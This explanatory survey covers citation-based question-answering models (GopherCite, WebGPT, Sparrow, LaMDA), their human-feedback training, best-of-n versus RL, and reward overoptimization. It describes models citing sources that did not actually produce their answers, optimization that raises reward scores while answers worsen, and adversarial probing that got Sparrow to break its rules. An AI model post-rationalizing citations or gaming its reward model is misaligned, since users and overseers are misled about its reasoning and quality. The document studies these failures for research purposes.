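In one of GopherCite's failures, a user asks what day the pubs ran dry in the poem "9-3". The model answers with a full date in March 1977 and quotes four lines as evidence. The lines are really in the poem, but none of them contains a date, so the date must have come from elsewhere.

A quotation that supports the answer may still have little to do with how the model arrived at it. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that they trained the model to make its answer and evidence agree, but did not try to guarantee that the evidence was the reason for the answer. Their reward model could not have detected the difference, because its input included the question, the answer and the chosen quotation but not the rest of the document. The researchers also deliberately separated answering from finding evidence in some early examples. For ELI5 questions, Gopher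 wrote the claim first, and a program then looked for similar text to serve as evidence.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, define this distinction. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. It is faithful if, in addition, the document was retrieved and had a causal effect on the statement. A model may state from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite a retrieved page that agrees. The researchers call this post-rationalization. The answer and citation would look the same if the model had taken the fact from the page, so nobody can detect post-rationalization from the output alone.

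They tested for it by taking short phrases, usually two to four tokens long, from a model's cited answers, adding them to other documents, and running the model again. They reasoned that a model that cites a document because of its content should not switch to an irrelevant one that happens to contain the phrase. The model was Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter system that Cohere built for answering from retrieved documents. It writes an answer without citations before writing one with them. It cited the altered document in 12% of cases when that document was chosen at random, and in 57% when the model had judged the document relevant but not cited it.

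These percentages cover only the cases in which the new answer repeated the old phrase, which happened 63–70% of the time. If the other cases count as negative, 57% falls to between 36% and 40%. No control run measured how often the model would have cited the same documents without the planted phrase.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added the control and counted every case. They gave the openly available model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct five passages per question and told it to end each sentence with exactly one citation. They then copied four consecutive words from a sentence into a passage the sentence had not cited. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same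 answer but now cited the cartoon, although the article on Ledger was still among the passages.

The control, which removes the planted words, matters most for passages the model had already cited for some other sentence. On Natural Questions, the model cited such a passage somewhere in its new answer in 58 of 69 cases (84%) with the planted words and in all 69 without them, so the 84% does not show that planting attracts citations. For passages the model had not cited, removing the words restores the original input exactly, so the control rate is zero and the whole effect comes from the planting.

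Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. Other researchers had trained them from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded a correct final answer. The table gives the percentage of sentences whose citation moved to the passage with the planted words. The first three question sets use Wikipedia, and RAGTruth uses other web text.

| Question set | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
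|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

For the original model, this was 145 of 1,123 sentences on the Wikipedia questions, or about one in eight. Rewarding correct answers did not noticeably improve the agents' citations. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about seven percentage points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. The researchers also gave every model the same passages instead of letting the agents search, so the result may not carry over to an agent that picks its own sources.

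The planting test can show that a citation follows surface wording, but a citation that does not move may still be unfaithful, because the model could have already known the answer. Some of the moved citations can also be read differently, because the planted words come from the answer. A passage about the Joker that now contains "Heath Ledger plays the" does offer some support for that answer. Wallat and colleagues propose a more direct test, which they did not run, that would change the relevant fact in the cited document. A model that relied on the document should then give a different answer or use other evidence. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), a study of how models produce citations internally, still describes faithfulness as an unverified assumption.

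The designs of 2021 and 2022 leave different amounts of room for post-rationalization. WebGPT and Sparrow gather evidence before answering, so they can't search for support afterwards, but they can still answer from memory and cite an extract that happens to agree. LaMDA drafts a reply before it searches, so the same reply can take one claim from the results and use them to support another it had already drafted. Its statement about Gascoigne's flower arranging was not in the draft, so it almost certainly came from the snippet. If a draft already contains a correct claim, the search may only confirm it, and the web address then shows where a reader can check the claim rather than where the model got it.

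Whether the model worked from the source it quotes may not matter to someone checking a single claim, since a quotation that supports the claim does so either way. It matters more when the reader cannot easily judge the support. Wallat and colleagues give the examples of legal and medical documents, where a reader may take a citation as a sign that the model worked from the source. It also matters to an engineer correcting a false answer, who needs to know whether the error came from the page or from the model's weights.

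### Claims that resist quotation

Some true claims have no sentence anywhere that would prove them. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher". Supporting it directly would take a list of every president's occupations, and probably no page makes the statement itself, because nobody has had a reason to. A model can find a quote for a negative claim mainly when somebody has explicitly denied the opposite. GopherCite could answer that people use all of their brain because a published article debunks the idea that they use only 10%. A page stating that Red Bull does not make people grow wings is much harder to find, while the advertising slogan is easy to find. A model that must quote something is therefore at a disadvantage when the true answer is too obvious for anyone to have written down.

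For such claims, the researchers suggest debate, in which a second model argues against the first. One quotation about a president who did AI research would refute the claim that none has, so the claim stands if the opponent searches and finds nothing. How much this proves depends on how well the opponent searches. The researchers also suggest letting a model argue from common sense, which would suit the Red Bull case better.

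Debate in this form does not help with statistical claims. Menick and colleagues give the example that less than 30% of Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word "foam". An opponent who finds one such article, or even fifty, has not refuted the claim. Unless someone has published the figure, the evidence has to be a count. If a program drew 200 plant articles at random and found the word in 10 of them, the estimate would be 5% with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, which would comfortably support the claim. But a reader would have to trust the sampling and the counting, and quoting any of the 200 articles would not help. Menick and colleagues say only that such claims need stronger protocols.

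More commonly, an answer combines facts from different places. GopherCite's answer about Castleford, for example, needed evidence for both the rugby team and the river. The syntax allows a new claim after each quotation, so a model could in principle give evidence for each claim in an answer, but GopherCite was built to support an answer with one quotation. Raters had to mark an answer as unsupported if they needed any further information to be convinced of all of it, but the instructions also told them to prefer shorter evidence, other things being equal.

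WebGPT can cite several extracts, which solves part of the problem. If two pages each give the length of a different bridge, the model can cite both and state which bridge is longer. The reader can check each length against its extract and compare them. In a longer argument, the conclusion may not follow even if every extract is accurate and every sentence has a citation, and no extract will show where the reasoning failed.

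## Collecting demonstrations and human judgements

OpenAI, DeepMind and Google paid some people to produce examples for a model to copy, such as a search followed by an answer with references, and others to judge what a model had written. Meta used both kinds of data, along with feedback from members of the public who talked to BlenderBot 3.

### Examples to imitate

Nakano and colleagues had contractors answer questions in a graphical version of WebGPT's text browser. The contractors had almost the same information and actions available as the model, and the browser recorded what they did as the commands the model would have to write. They produced 6,209 demonstrations, which took about 15 minutes each, or around 1,550 hours in total. ELI5 supplied 92% of the questions, and most of the rest were trivia, school science questions, or questions written by people trying out the model.

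For GopherCite, Menick and colleagues avoided the cost of human demonstrations by having the base model, Gopher, write the examples. They prompted it with a few worked answers and generated tens of thousands of candidates, each with a quotation. Contractors judged the candidates, and the researchers kept about 5,000 that were plausible and supported. They had also tried using a fixed template to convert the annotated answers in Natural Questions into training examples, but the resulting models were poor and their answers lacked variety.

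Generating examples with a prompted model requires a base model that already succeeds some of the time, as Gopher did on about a fifth of ELI5 questions. The examples can only contain things the base model already does, whereas a person using WebGPT's browser can demonstrate a strategy that GPT-3 would never have tried, such as leaving a page to search for a term found on it.

Crowdworkers corrected LaMDA's replies, either while talking with the model or while reading through earlier conversations one turn at a time. For each reply, they decided whether it made a claim about the outside world that went beyond common sense. If it didn't, they marked it as good. Otherwise they looked up the claim, using the same toolset as the model, and could then rewrite the reply and add the web address of any page they used. The training data included both their queries and the rewritten replies, so the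 model could learn to produce each.

Thoppilan and colleagues collected 4,000 conversations with 40,000 turns for this purpose. In another 1,000 conversations, with 9,000 turns, crowdworkers marked whether the model's queries and revisions were correct, and the researchers used these labels to train LaMDA to rank its own candidates. To save effort on claims like "horses have four legs", the researchers treated a claim as common knowledge if three crowdworkers all knew it to be true.

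### Choosing between two answers

LaMDA's corrections show which words were wrong and what should replace them. WebGPT's comparisons contain much less information. A rater spends about 10 minutes comparing two answers, but the training data records only which was better, or that they were equally good. However, comparisons can train a model to write better answers than its demonstrators could.

Nakano and colleagues collected 21,548 comparisons, which took about 3,600 hours. They trained the final reward models on around 16,000 of these and kept the rest for evaluation. The compared answers came from models of several sizes at different stages of training, because the researchers reused comparisons they had collected to tune their methods.

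Fifty-six contractors produced the demonstrations and comparisons. Ten came from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and 46 from Surge AI, a data-labelling company. Most had at least an undergraduate degree, and all completed a paid trial of a few hours before joining. The five most active contractors supplied about half of the data, so their preferences had a large influence on the reward model.

The researchers gave raters a procedure with seven steps:

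1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or should not be answered. A flagged question ends the task.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate how trustworthy each reference is, if the answer relies on it.
4. Mark how well supported and how relevant each claim in the answer is.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the second answer.
6. Compare the answers on unsupported information, irrelevant information, coherence, and the usefulness of what they contain at each level of support.
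7. Give a final rating of which answer is more useful overall.

For the final rating, raters were to consider, in order, unsupported information, whether the answer addressed the core question, additional helpful information, coherence and citation errors, and irrelevant material. They could use their own judgement about how to weigh these.

The researchers used only the final rating for training, and merged "much better" with "better". They also tried having the reward model predict some of the other ratings, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. The earlier steps could still help by making raters check the references before choosing. For most of the project, though, raters had to complete all seven steps in only 10% of tasks, and just the final rating in the rest.

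GopherCite's raters followed a shorter procedure. They marked whether each of two answers was plausible and whether it was supported by its quotation, then chose the better answer or declared a tie. Menick and colleagues trained their reward model on 33,242 rated pairs. Unlike WebGPT's developers, they also used the judgements of individual answers. Half of the model's training loss came from predicting whether each answer was both plausible and supported.

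### Judging support instead of truth

WebGPT's raters judged whether a reliable reference backed each claim in an answer or whether the claim was common knowledge. They did not have to find out whether the answer was true, because Nakano and colleagues thought that having contractors do independent research would be too difficult and subjective.

If an answer claims that a vitamin prevents colds and cites a magazine article about a successful trial, a rater can read the cited extract and decide in a few minutes whether it supports the claim. To find out whether the vitamin works, the rater would have to look for other trials, assess their methods and decide what to do if they disagreed. Two raters could easily read different studies and reach opposite conclusions. Checking support is faster and follows a procedure that researchers can describe exactly, so the labels should be more consistent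 and each one more useful for training.

The rater sees only the evidence that the model chose. If the model cites one trial that found a benefit and omits ten that found none, the rater can't tell from the screen, and the reward model learns to give the one-sided answer a high score. The procedure also relies on raters to decide which sources to trust. The researchers made difficult decisions about this in their instructions and did not expect everyone to agree with them. WebGPT did not seem to learn much of the nuance in these instructions.

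The exception for common knowledge also lets a misconception pass without a reference if most raters share it. LaMDA's three-person rule has the same weakness.

### From ratings to scores

WebGPT's developers interpret the difference between two answers' reward-model scores as the log-odds that a rater will prefer one to the other. If answer A scores r_A and answer B scores r_B, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

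p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 1 higher than B, the odds in favour of A are e to 1, or about 2.72 to 1, so p is 2.72 / 3.72, or about 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%.

Training compares this prediction with what the rater chose, using the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −y · ln(p) − (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)

y is 1 if the rater preferred A, 0 if the rater preferred B and ½ if the rater called them equally good. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the loss is 0.31 when the rater chose A and 1.31 when the rater chose B. For a tie, the loss is 0.81, which training can reduce to 0.69 by making the two scores equal.

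The loss also determines how the model handles disagreement. Suppose raters see many pairs like this one and choose the answer like A 73% of the time. The average loss is 0.58 if the model scores that answer 1 point higher, 0.69 if it scores both the same, and 0.86 if it scores that answer 3 points higher, because each choice of the other answer then adds a large penalty. The loss is therefore lowest when the scores reproduce the split among raters, so a small difference can mean either that the answers are about equally good or that people disagree about them.

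This loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. Glaese and colleagues added a term to Sparrow's loss that keeps the scores centred around zero. When a rater marked every reply as bad, they also added an imaginary reply with a score of zero and treated it as the winner, which pushed the real replies' scores below zero. Because Sparrow's raters often chose among more than two replies, the researchers used a more general formula, in which each reply's probability is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of that quantity over all the replies. With two replies, this is the same as the formula above.

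These scores give a rough idea of how much additional data helped WebGPT. Nakano and colleagues found that doubling the demonstrations raised the score of the model's answers by about 0.13, enough for raters to prefer the new answers about 53% of the time. Doubling the comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8%. If these trends continued beyond the full datasets, achieving the same gains again would have required another 1,550 hours of demonstrations or 3,600 hours of comparisons.

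### How far raters agree

WebGPT's raters agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time. The researchers had completed about 100 comparisons and gave the same ones to every rater. If one person called the answers equal and the other preferred one, the researchers counted this as half an agreement. People choosing at random would agree about half the time, so 73% is a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Raters agreed with the researchers about as often as with each other, so most of the disagreement probably came from pairs that were hard to judge rather than from raters misunderstanding the instructions.

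If two raters agree on 73% of pairs, the best possible accuracy for a reward model predicting a single rater's choices is between 73% and 84%, leaving ties aside. The upper limit applies if all pairs are equally hard and each rater independently picks the more popular answer 84% of the time. Two raters then agree on 0.84² + 0.16², or about 73%, of the pairs, while a model that always predicts the more popular answer matches a single rater 84% of the time. The lower limit applies if 46% of the pairs are obvious and the rest are coin tosses. Raters still agree 73% of the time, but no model can predict their choices more often than that.

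Random disagreement between raters mostly averages out over thousands of comparisons, but errors that raters share remain, and agreement rates can't detect them. If every rater trusts the same unreliable magazine, their ratings will agree, and the reward model will learn to give higher scores to answers that cite it.

Menick and colleagues tested contractors on comparisons that the researchers had judged themselves, and used training data only from those who matched at least 85% of the researchers' preferences. The 85% was a condition for joining, while WebGPT's 74% was measured among people already at work, so the two figures don't show that GopherCite's labels were better. Selecting raters this way probably reduces noise, but it also makes the labels reflect the researchers' own preferences more closely.

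Sparrow's raters were native English speakers living in the UK with at least an undergraduate degree. They completed a tutorial, and Glaese and colleagues discarded the data of anyone who failed more than a quarter of the comprehension checks. The raters still agreed only 67% of the time when choosing the best of three replies. Chance agreement would be 33%, so this is roughly as far above chance as the figure for WebGPT. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44. The researchers considered this fairly low but cited earlier work in which models improved despite similar disagreement.

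### Sparrow's two tasks

In Sparrow's preference task, a rater sees an unfinished conversation and picks the best of several continuations. The chosen line becomes part of the conversation, and the task repeats. The model writes the user's lines as well as its own, and the rater chooses among those too. Glaese and colleagues collected 49,861 comparisons, about two-thirds of them with four options, and reused another 23,412 from GopherCite. During training, they added a random reply from a different conversation to each comparison so that the reward model would learn to penalise off-topic answers.

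In the second task, adversarial probing, a rater tries to make Sparrow break a rule. The researchers wrote 23 rules, each short enough to understand on its own:

- Four concern helpfulness, such as staying on topic and not repeating itself.
- Seven prohibit stereotypes, insults, threats and other abuse.
- Four prohibit pretending to be human, for example by claiming to have a body or feelings.
- Seven concern misinformation, including medical, legal and financial advice and conspiracy theories.
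- One is a general rule against harmful statements.

The rater sees one rule, tries to get Sparrow to break it in conversation, and then judges whether Sparrow did. The researchers collected 14,576 of these conversations and used the ratings to train a second reward model, which estimates the probability that Sparrow broke a given rule in a conversation. A model trained on preferences alone could not replace it, because when the researchers trained Sparrow to maximise only the preference scores, raters liked its replies much more than those of the model without this training, but Sparrow also broke more rules.

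Google had used a similar approach for LaMDA. Crowdworkers held 8,000 conversations, some of them attempts to provoke unsafe replies, and other crowdworkers labelled each reply against a list of safety objectives. Thoppilan and colleagues then combined those labels into a single safety score. To test whether separate rules were better, Glaese and colleagues asked raters to probe for a specific rule in 538 conversations and for any harm in 540. Other raters then checked all the conversations against every rule.

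Raters who had a specific rule to target were more likely to get the model to break it. The later raters also agreed with each other more when asked about specific rules, with an alpha of 0.53, compared with 0.37 for the general rule. Given one conversation with a breach and one without, the reward model ranked them correctly 85% of the time when trained to judge each rule separately, and 77% when trained only to detect harm in general. But the general rule also found at least 19 conversations containing a kind of harm that none of the specific rules covered.

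### How often Sparrow broke its rules

Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of conversations under adversarial probing. This figure covers 18 rules, excluding the general one and the four on helpfulness. The main baseline was Chinchilla with a prompt describing how to behave but no further training. Glaese and colleagues report that Sparrow's violation rate was much lower than the baseline's for most rules. Supervised fine-tuning alone also reduced violations compared with the prompted model.

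The 8% comes from conversations in which people tried to make Sparrow break a rule, so it doesn't estimate how often Sparrow would do so in ordinary use. More skilled or persistent attackers might succeed more often. The person who tried to make Sparrow break a rule also judged whether it had, and checked only that rule, so the figure leaves out violations of other rules. A model can reach 0% by refusing every question, so the researchers reported violations together with how often raters preferred the replies.

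Training did not help with the rules against stereotypes, microaggressions (subtle expressions of bias), insults, medical advice and legal advice. The researchers suggest two reasons besides the persuasive web pages described earlier. Many raters in the preference task had never seen the rules, so they may have chosen replies that broke them. The researchers had also collected less data on distressing subjects to protect raters' well-being. For some of the rules, the table shows how many ratings were collected and how often the models used during development broke each rule.

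| Rule | Ratings | Broken during data collection | One of the five without improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No claims to feelings or opinions | 4,302 | 41% | No |
| No medical advice | 1,168 | 19% | Yes |
| No legal advice | 1,022 | 8% | Yes |
| No insults | 562 | 14% | Yes |
| No stereotypes | 546 | 14% | Yes |
| No hate or harassment | 539 | 14% | No |
| No threats | 517 | 9% | No |
| No microaggressions | 515 | 10% | Yes |
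| No sexual aggression | 284 | 13% | No |

A lack of data can't fully explain the failures. The rules against threats and sexual aggression were not among them, yet the rules on medical and legal advice had about twice as many ratings as the threats rule, and the sexual aggression rule had the fewest of all. The difference may be partly in how easy a breach is to recognise. A threat is usually obvious, but a rater has to decide where general medical information ends and medical advice begins. Raters agreed relatively little about microaggressions, and the researchers suggest improving agreement through better instructions and training.

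## Choosing an answer: best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning

A laboratory can use a reward model for best-of-n sampling, which needs extra computation for every question, or for reinforcement learning (RL), which needs most of its extra computation during training. OpenAI tried both methods on WebGPT, as did DeepMind on GopherCite. Best-of-n sampling was clearly better for WebGPT, while GopherCite's results depended on the kind of question.

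### Drawing many answers and keeping one

In WebGPT, the behaviour-cloned model produces each of the n answers in a separate browsing session. The sessions differ because the program samples each token from the model's probabilities.

Best-of-n sampling needs no training beyond the reward model, and it has few settings. Nakano and colleagues used 4, 16 or 64 samples and tuned the temperature, which controls how random the draws are. At a temperature near zero, the model would write almost the same answer every time, leaving little to choose between. They settled on 0.8, which makes the draws slightly less random than they would be under the model's own probabilities.

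Best-of-n sampling can only return answers that the original model could have written, and it can make an answer at most n times as probable, because the answer must appear in at least one of the n draws to be chosen. If the original model writes a certain strange answer once in a million attempts, a best-of-64 system will return it at most 64 times in a million, however high the reward model scores it.

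### Training the model on its scores

WebGPT's developers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an RL algorithm from 2017. Training started from the behaviour-cloned model and repeated these steps:

1. The program gives the model a question. Nine in ten came from ELI5 and the rest from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions.
2. The model browses and writes an answer. The program sets the limit on browsing actions at random, between 20 and 100.
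3. The reward model scores the answer and its references.
4. The program subtracts a penalty for every token to which the model now gives a higher probability than the behaviour-cloned model did, and adds a bonus where the probability is lower.
5. A second network, the value function, estimates at each point how much reward the rest of the session will bring. The program compares this estimate with the reward that followed. The difference is called the advantage.
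6. An optimisation procedure makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable.

PPO limits how much step 6 can change the model in one round. With WebGPT's settings, once a token has become about 20% more or less probable than when the model wrote it, moving its probability further in the same direction no longer improves the training objective.

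The total reward for a session is

reward = r(answer) − 0.02 · Σ ln( p_new(token) / p_old(token) )

where r is the reward model's score, p_old is the behaviour-cloned model's probability, and the sum runs over every token the model wrote. If training doubles a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.2, the penalty for that token is 0.02 × 0.69, or about 0.014. Averaged over many sessions, the sum is the KL divergence between the two models.

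Each browsing session yields only one score, so the developers had the model write 15 more answers from the same references. This roughly halved the number of samples needed for training.

GopherCite was trained with advantage actor-critic (A2C), an older and simpler algorithm than PPO. The model receives a question with one to five documents, then writes an answer and a quotation. As in PPO, a value function predicts the final reward at each token. If it predicts 1.0 and the answer earns 1.6, the advantage is 0.6, and the update makes the token more probable. Unlike PPO, A2C doesn't limit how much one update can change a token's probability.

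Menick and colleagues put their KL penalty in the training loss instead of the reward:

loss = 0.1 · (KL term) + 0.9 · (A2C loss)

They expected that without this term the model would collapse onto a single answer that the reward model scored highly. They trained for 520 steps and, to save memory, left the first 48 of the network's 80 layers unchanged.

### How far each method moves the answers

KL divergence measures how far each method moves the system from the original, so it allows the two to be compared. To calculate it in nats, one samples answers from the changed system, divides each answer's new probability by its old one, and averages the natural logarithms of these ratios. A divergence of 3 nats means that a typical answer from the changed system is about e³, or 20, times as probable as it was before.

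For best-of-n sampling, a formula gives the divergence without any measurement:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

OpenAI's April 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the intuition. If a program keeps sampling until it gets an answer in the top 1/n of the model's answers, each of those top answers becomes n times as probable, and the divergence is log n. Best-of-n sampling does nearly this, but it sometimes returns an answer from outside the top 1/n, so its divergence is slightly smaller.

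To derive the exact formula, let u be the fraction of the model's answers that score lower than a given answer. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An answer wins if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability u^(n−1). Since any of the n draws could be the winner, best-of-n sampling multiplies the answer's probability by n · u^(n−1). The logarithm of that factor is log n + (n − 1) · log u. Among winning answers, the average of log u is −1/n, which gives the formula.

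| n | KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 |

The derivation assumes that no two answers tie, but a model can write the same answer twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the formula is in general an upper bound on the true value, and they proposed a closer estimate.

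The bound can be loose. Suppose a model has only two possible answers, each with probability ½, and the reward model scores one higher. Best-of-64 returns the higher-scoring answer almost every time. This roughly doubles its probability, so the divergence is about log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.17. WebGPT's answers are paragraphs written after separate browsing sessions, so exact repeats must be rare and the formula should be close. GopherCite answers many Natural Questions items with a single name or date, so repeats are more likely and the formula may overstate the divergence.

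When Nakano and colleagues stopped training, the KL divergence of WebGPT's 175-billion-parameter RL model from the behaviour-cloned model was about 12 nats per session. It was 6.8 nats for the 13-billion model and 10.5 for the 760-million model. Best-of-n sampling would need an n of about 440,000 to reach 12 nats.

This doesn't mean that RL had improved the answers more. If a model used to write "fall" and "autumn" equally often and training makes it always write "autumn", each such choice adds 0.69 nats without improving the answer. Seventeen such choices would account for almost all of the 12 nats. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that RL needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, and they advise against using KL to compare the two. KL works better for tracking a single method during training.

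### What WebGPT and GopherCite gained

Among the 175-billion-parameter models, raters preferred WebGPT's best-of-64 answers to single answers from the behaviour-cloned model 68% of the time, and preferred the RL model's answers to those same single answers 58% of the time. On the reward model's scale, these are gains of about 0.75 and 0.32. Doubling the demonstrations added 0.13, and doubling the number of parameters added about 0.09. If the gains are consistent on this scale, raters would choose best-of-64 over RL in about 61% of direct comparisons.

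Sampling many answers from the RL model did little better than sampling them from the behaviour-cloned model, so Nakano and colleagues left RL out of the three systems they evaluated in full.

Menick and colleagues measured how often raters found GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported. The margins in the table are 90% intervals.

| Model and selection | Natural Questions (115 questions) | ELI5 (121 questions) |
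|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one answer | 50.4% ± 7.7 | 36.4% ± 7.2 |
| RL, one answer | 60.9% ± 7.5 | 46.3% ± 7.5 |
| Supervised, best of 64 | 80.0% ± 6.1 | 57.9% ± 7.4 |
| RL, best of 64 (ELI5: best of 16) | 74.8% ± 6.7 | 66.9% ± 7.0 |

Choosing among many answers clearly helps. On Natural Questions, it raised the supervised model's pass rate by almost 30 percentage points, about five times the standard error of the difference. RL without selection raised the pass rate by about 10 points, or 12 questions, on each of the two question sets. Neither of these RL gains would be convincing alone, but two gains of the same size on separate questions are unlikely to be due to chance.

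With selection, the supervised model led by 5 points (6 questions) on Natural Questions, and the RL model led by 9 points (11 questions) on ELI5. Both differences could be chance. Menick and colleagues also report that the RL model led on ELI5 at every number of samples they tried, which makes its advantage there a little more credible. But they chose 16 samples for that model because that number did best on these same questions, so the 66.9% is probably slightly too high. When raters compared ELI5 answers from the two systems with human ones, with each system choosing from 64 samples, the systems scored about one percentage point apart.

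Both laboratories found that RL improves answers when the model samples only one, but that sampling many and selecting the best improves them more. Only WebGPT's results show clearly that RL adds little when combined with selection.

### Why selection did so well

A best-of-64 system gets 64 attempts at each question, while the RL model in WebGPT's main comparison got one. The 68% and 58% figures therefore compare systems that use very different amounts of compute to answer a question. Extra attempts also helped after RL. GopherCite's RL model improved from 60.9% to 74.8% on Natural Questions when it had 64 attempts to select from.

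WebGPT suggests that browsing may make the extra attempts in best-of-n sampling especially valuable. With 64 sessions, the model can follow many different links, and the reward model scores the answers after the pages have proved useful or useless. RL instead has to teach the model to predict which links are worth following.

Lazaridou and colleagues' results with prompted Gopher give some indirect support for this idea. On Natural Questions, increasing the number of attempts from one to 200 added about 4 points when the model answered from memory, and almost 10 when the attempts drew on 50 different paragraphs. The system chose among answers using the model's own probabilities rather than a reward model, so the comparison shows only that variety in sources can matter.

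A loss of variety may also explain why the two methods combine badly. RL makes high-scoring answers more probable, so repeated samples become more alike. Suppose one model has a 40% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt, and another always answers 60% of questions correctly and always fails on the rest. The second is better with one attempt. With four attempts and a perfect reward model, the first succeeds 87% of the time (1 − 0.6⁴), and the second still only 60%.

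Menick and colleagues suggest that their RL model's result on Natural Questions was weaker partly because its samples had lost variety. Selection added 30 points to the supervised model on that dataset and only 14 to the RL model, which fits this explanation. But on ELI5 it added about 21 points to each, even though the RL model had only 16 samples to choose from. A general loss of variety should have reduced the gain on both datasets.

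Their other explanation fits both results better. They used four ELI5 questions for every Natural Questions item during RL because they cared more about long explanations, so the RL model may have improved more on ELI5 questions than on short factual ones. The differences are only 6 and 11 questions, though, and may be due to chance.

RL is also harder to set up well. Each round of WebGPT's PPO training took several hours, and the researchers used human evaluations sparingly because they were expensive and noisy. They had human raters compare only a couple of stopping points for the 175-billion-parameter model, then applied what they learned to the smaller models. Because of a bug, RL at the two smaller sizes also used a different version of the reward model than best-of-n sampling did. Better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

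Nakano and colleagues closed much of the initial gap between the behaviour-cloned baseline and the RL model by tuning how long they trained the baseline and how randomly it sampled. Without this tuning, RL would have looked considerably more useful than it was.

### Scores that rise while answers get worse

The remaining explanation is overoptimization. A reward model's scores become unreliable for answers unlike those it was trained on. WebGPT's reward model was trained mainly on answers from behaviour-cloned models and best-of-n systems, so its training data included few answers of the kind that RL produces. RL could also make a previously rare answer common, which best-of-64 cannot do.

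GopherCite shows a possible sign of the same problem. As more samples were drawn from its RL model, raters found fewer of the selected ELI5 answers plausible. The reward model's score for the selected answer can only go up with more samples, so its scores and the raters' judgements of plausibility had begun to diverge.

To detect overoptimization, a developer needs a separate evaluation of the chosen answers. Human raters can provide one, but Nakano and colleagues wanted to compare many model sizes and values of n, so they trained a second 175-billion-parameter reward model, the validation reward model, on a separate part of the comparisons. The original reward model chose the answers, and the validation model scored them.

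If the original model has mistakenly learned to give high scores to a certain turn of phrase, a validation model trained on other comparisons will probably not have learned the same error. Its score therefore stops rising when selection starts to exploit that error. But the two models share some mistakes because they have the same network design and their training comparisons came from the same raters. The researchers found that the validation score predicted human preference well up to n = 64, though they expected it to become too optimistic at much larger n. It was less reliable for models trained with RL.

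### Estimating best-of-n from a few samples

To measure best-of-n, Nakano and colleagues drew one batch of N answers and calculated the average validation score of the top answer across every possible group of n in the batch. Drawing 64 new answers for each measurement of best-of-64, and recording only the top answer's validation score, would waste almost all of them.

They sorted the batch by the original reward model's score, from lowest to highest. The answer in position i wins a group if it belongs to the group and the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 answers below it. There are C(i − 1, n − 1) such groups out of C(N, n) in total, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The estimate is the average validation score, with each answer weighted by its share of wins:

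estimate = Σ [ C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n) ] · (validation score of answer i)

With N = 4 and n = 2, there are six possible pairs. The lowest-ranked answer is the better one in none of them, the second-lowest in one, the second-highest in two and the highest in three. The table adds invented scores for the four answers.

| Position | Original score | Validation score | Weight for n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
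| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 2/6 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 3/6 |

The estimate for best-of-2 is (0.5 + 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.7) / 6, or 0.73. The same four answers give 0.58 for a single draw, 0.75 for best-of-3 and 0.70 for best-of-4. The validation score peaks at n = 3 and falls at n = 4 because the original model gives its highest score to an answer that the validation model ranks second. A real evaluation would average the estimates over many questions.

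### Laws of overoptimization

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a similar idea to study overoptimisation on a larger scale. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

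The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score generally kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)

RL: R = d · (α − β · log d)

In both, α describes how fast the answers improve at first and β how strongly overoptimization lowers the score. Both values depend on the proxy and differ between the methods. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples. Best-of-64 would reach 99% of the peak score, and at 16 nats the whole gain would be lost.

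The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000. The formula then predicted the result of a later experiment up to n = 60,000. This is better evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen.

They separate two causes of overoptimization, one of which is noise. If a proxy score is the true quality plus random error, selecting a high score partly selects for errors that raise the score. When quality and error follow bell curves of equal width, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better in true quality. The gains are therefore smaller than they appear, but more selection still improves the answers.

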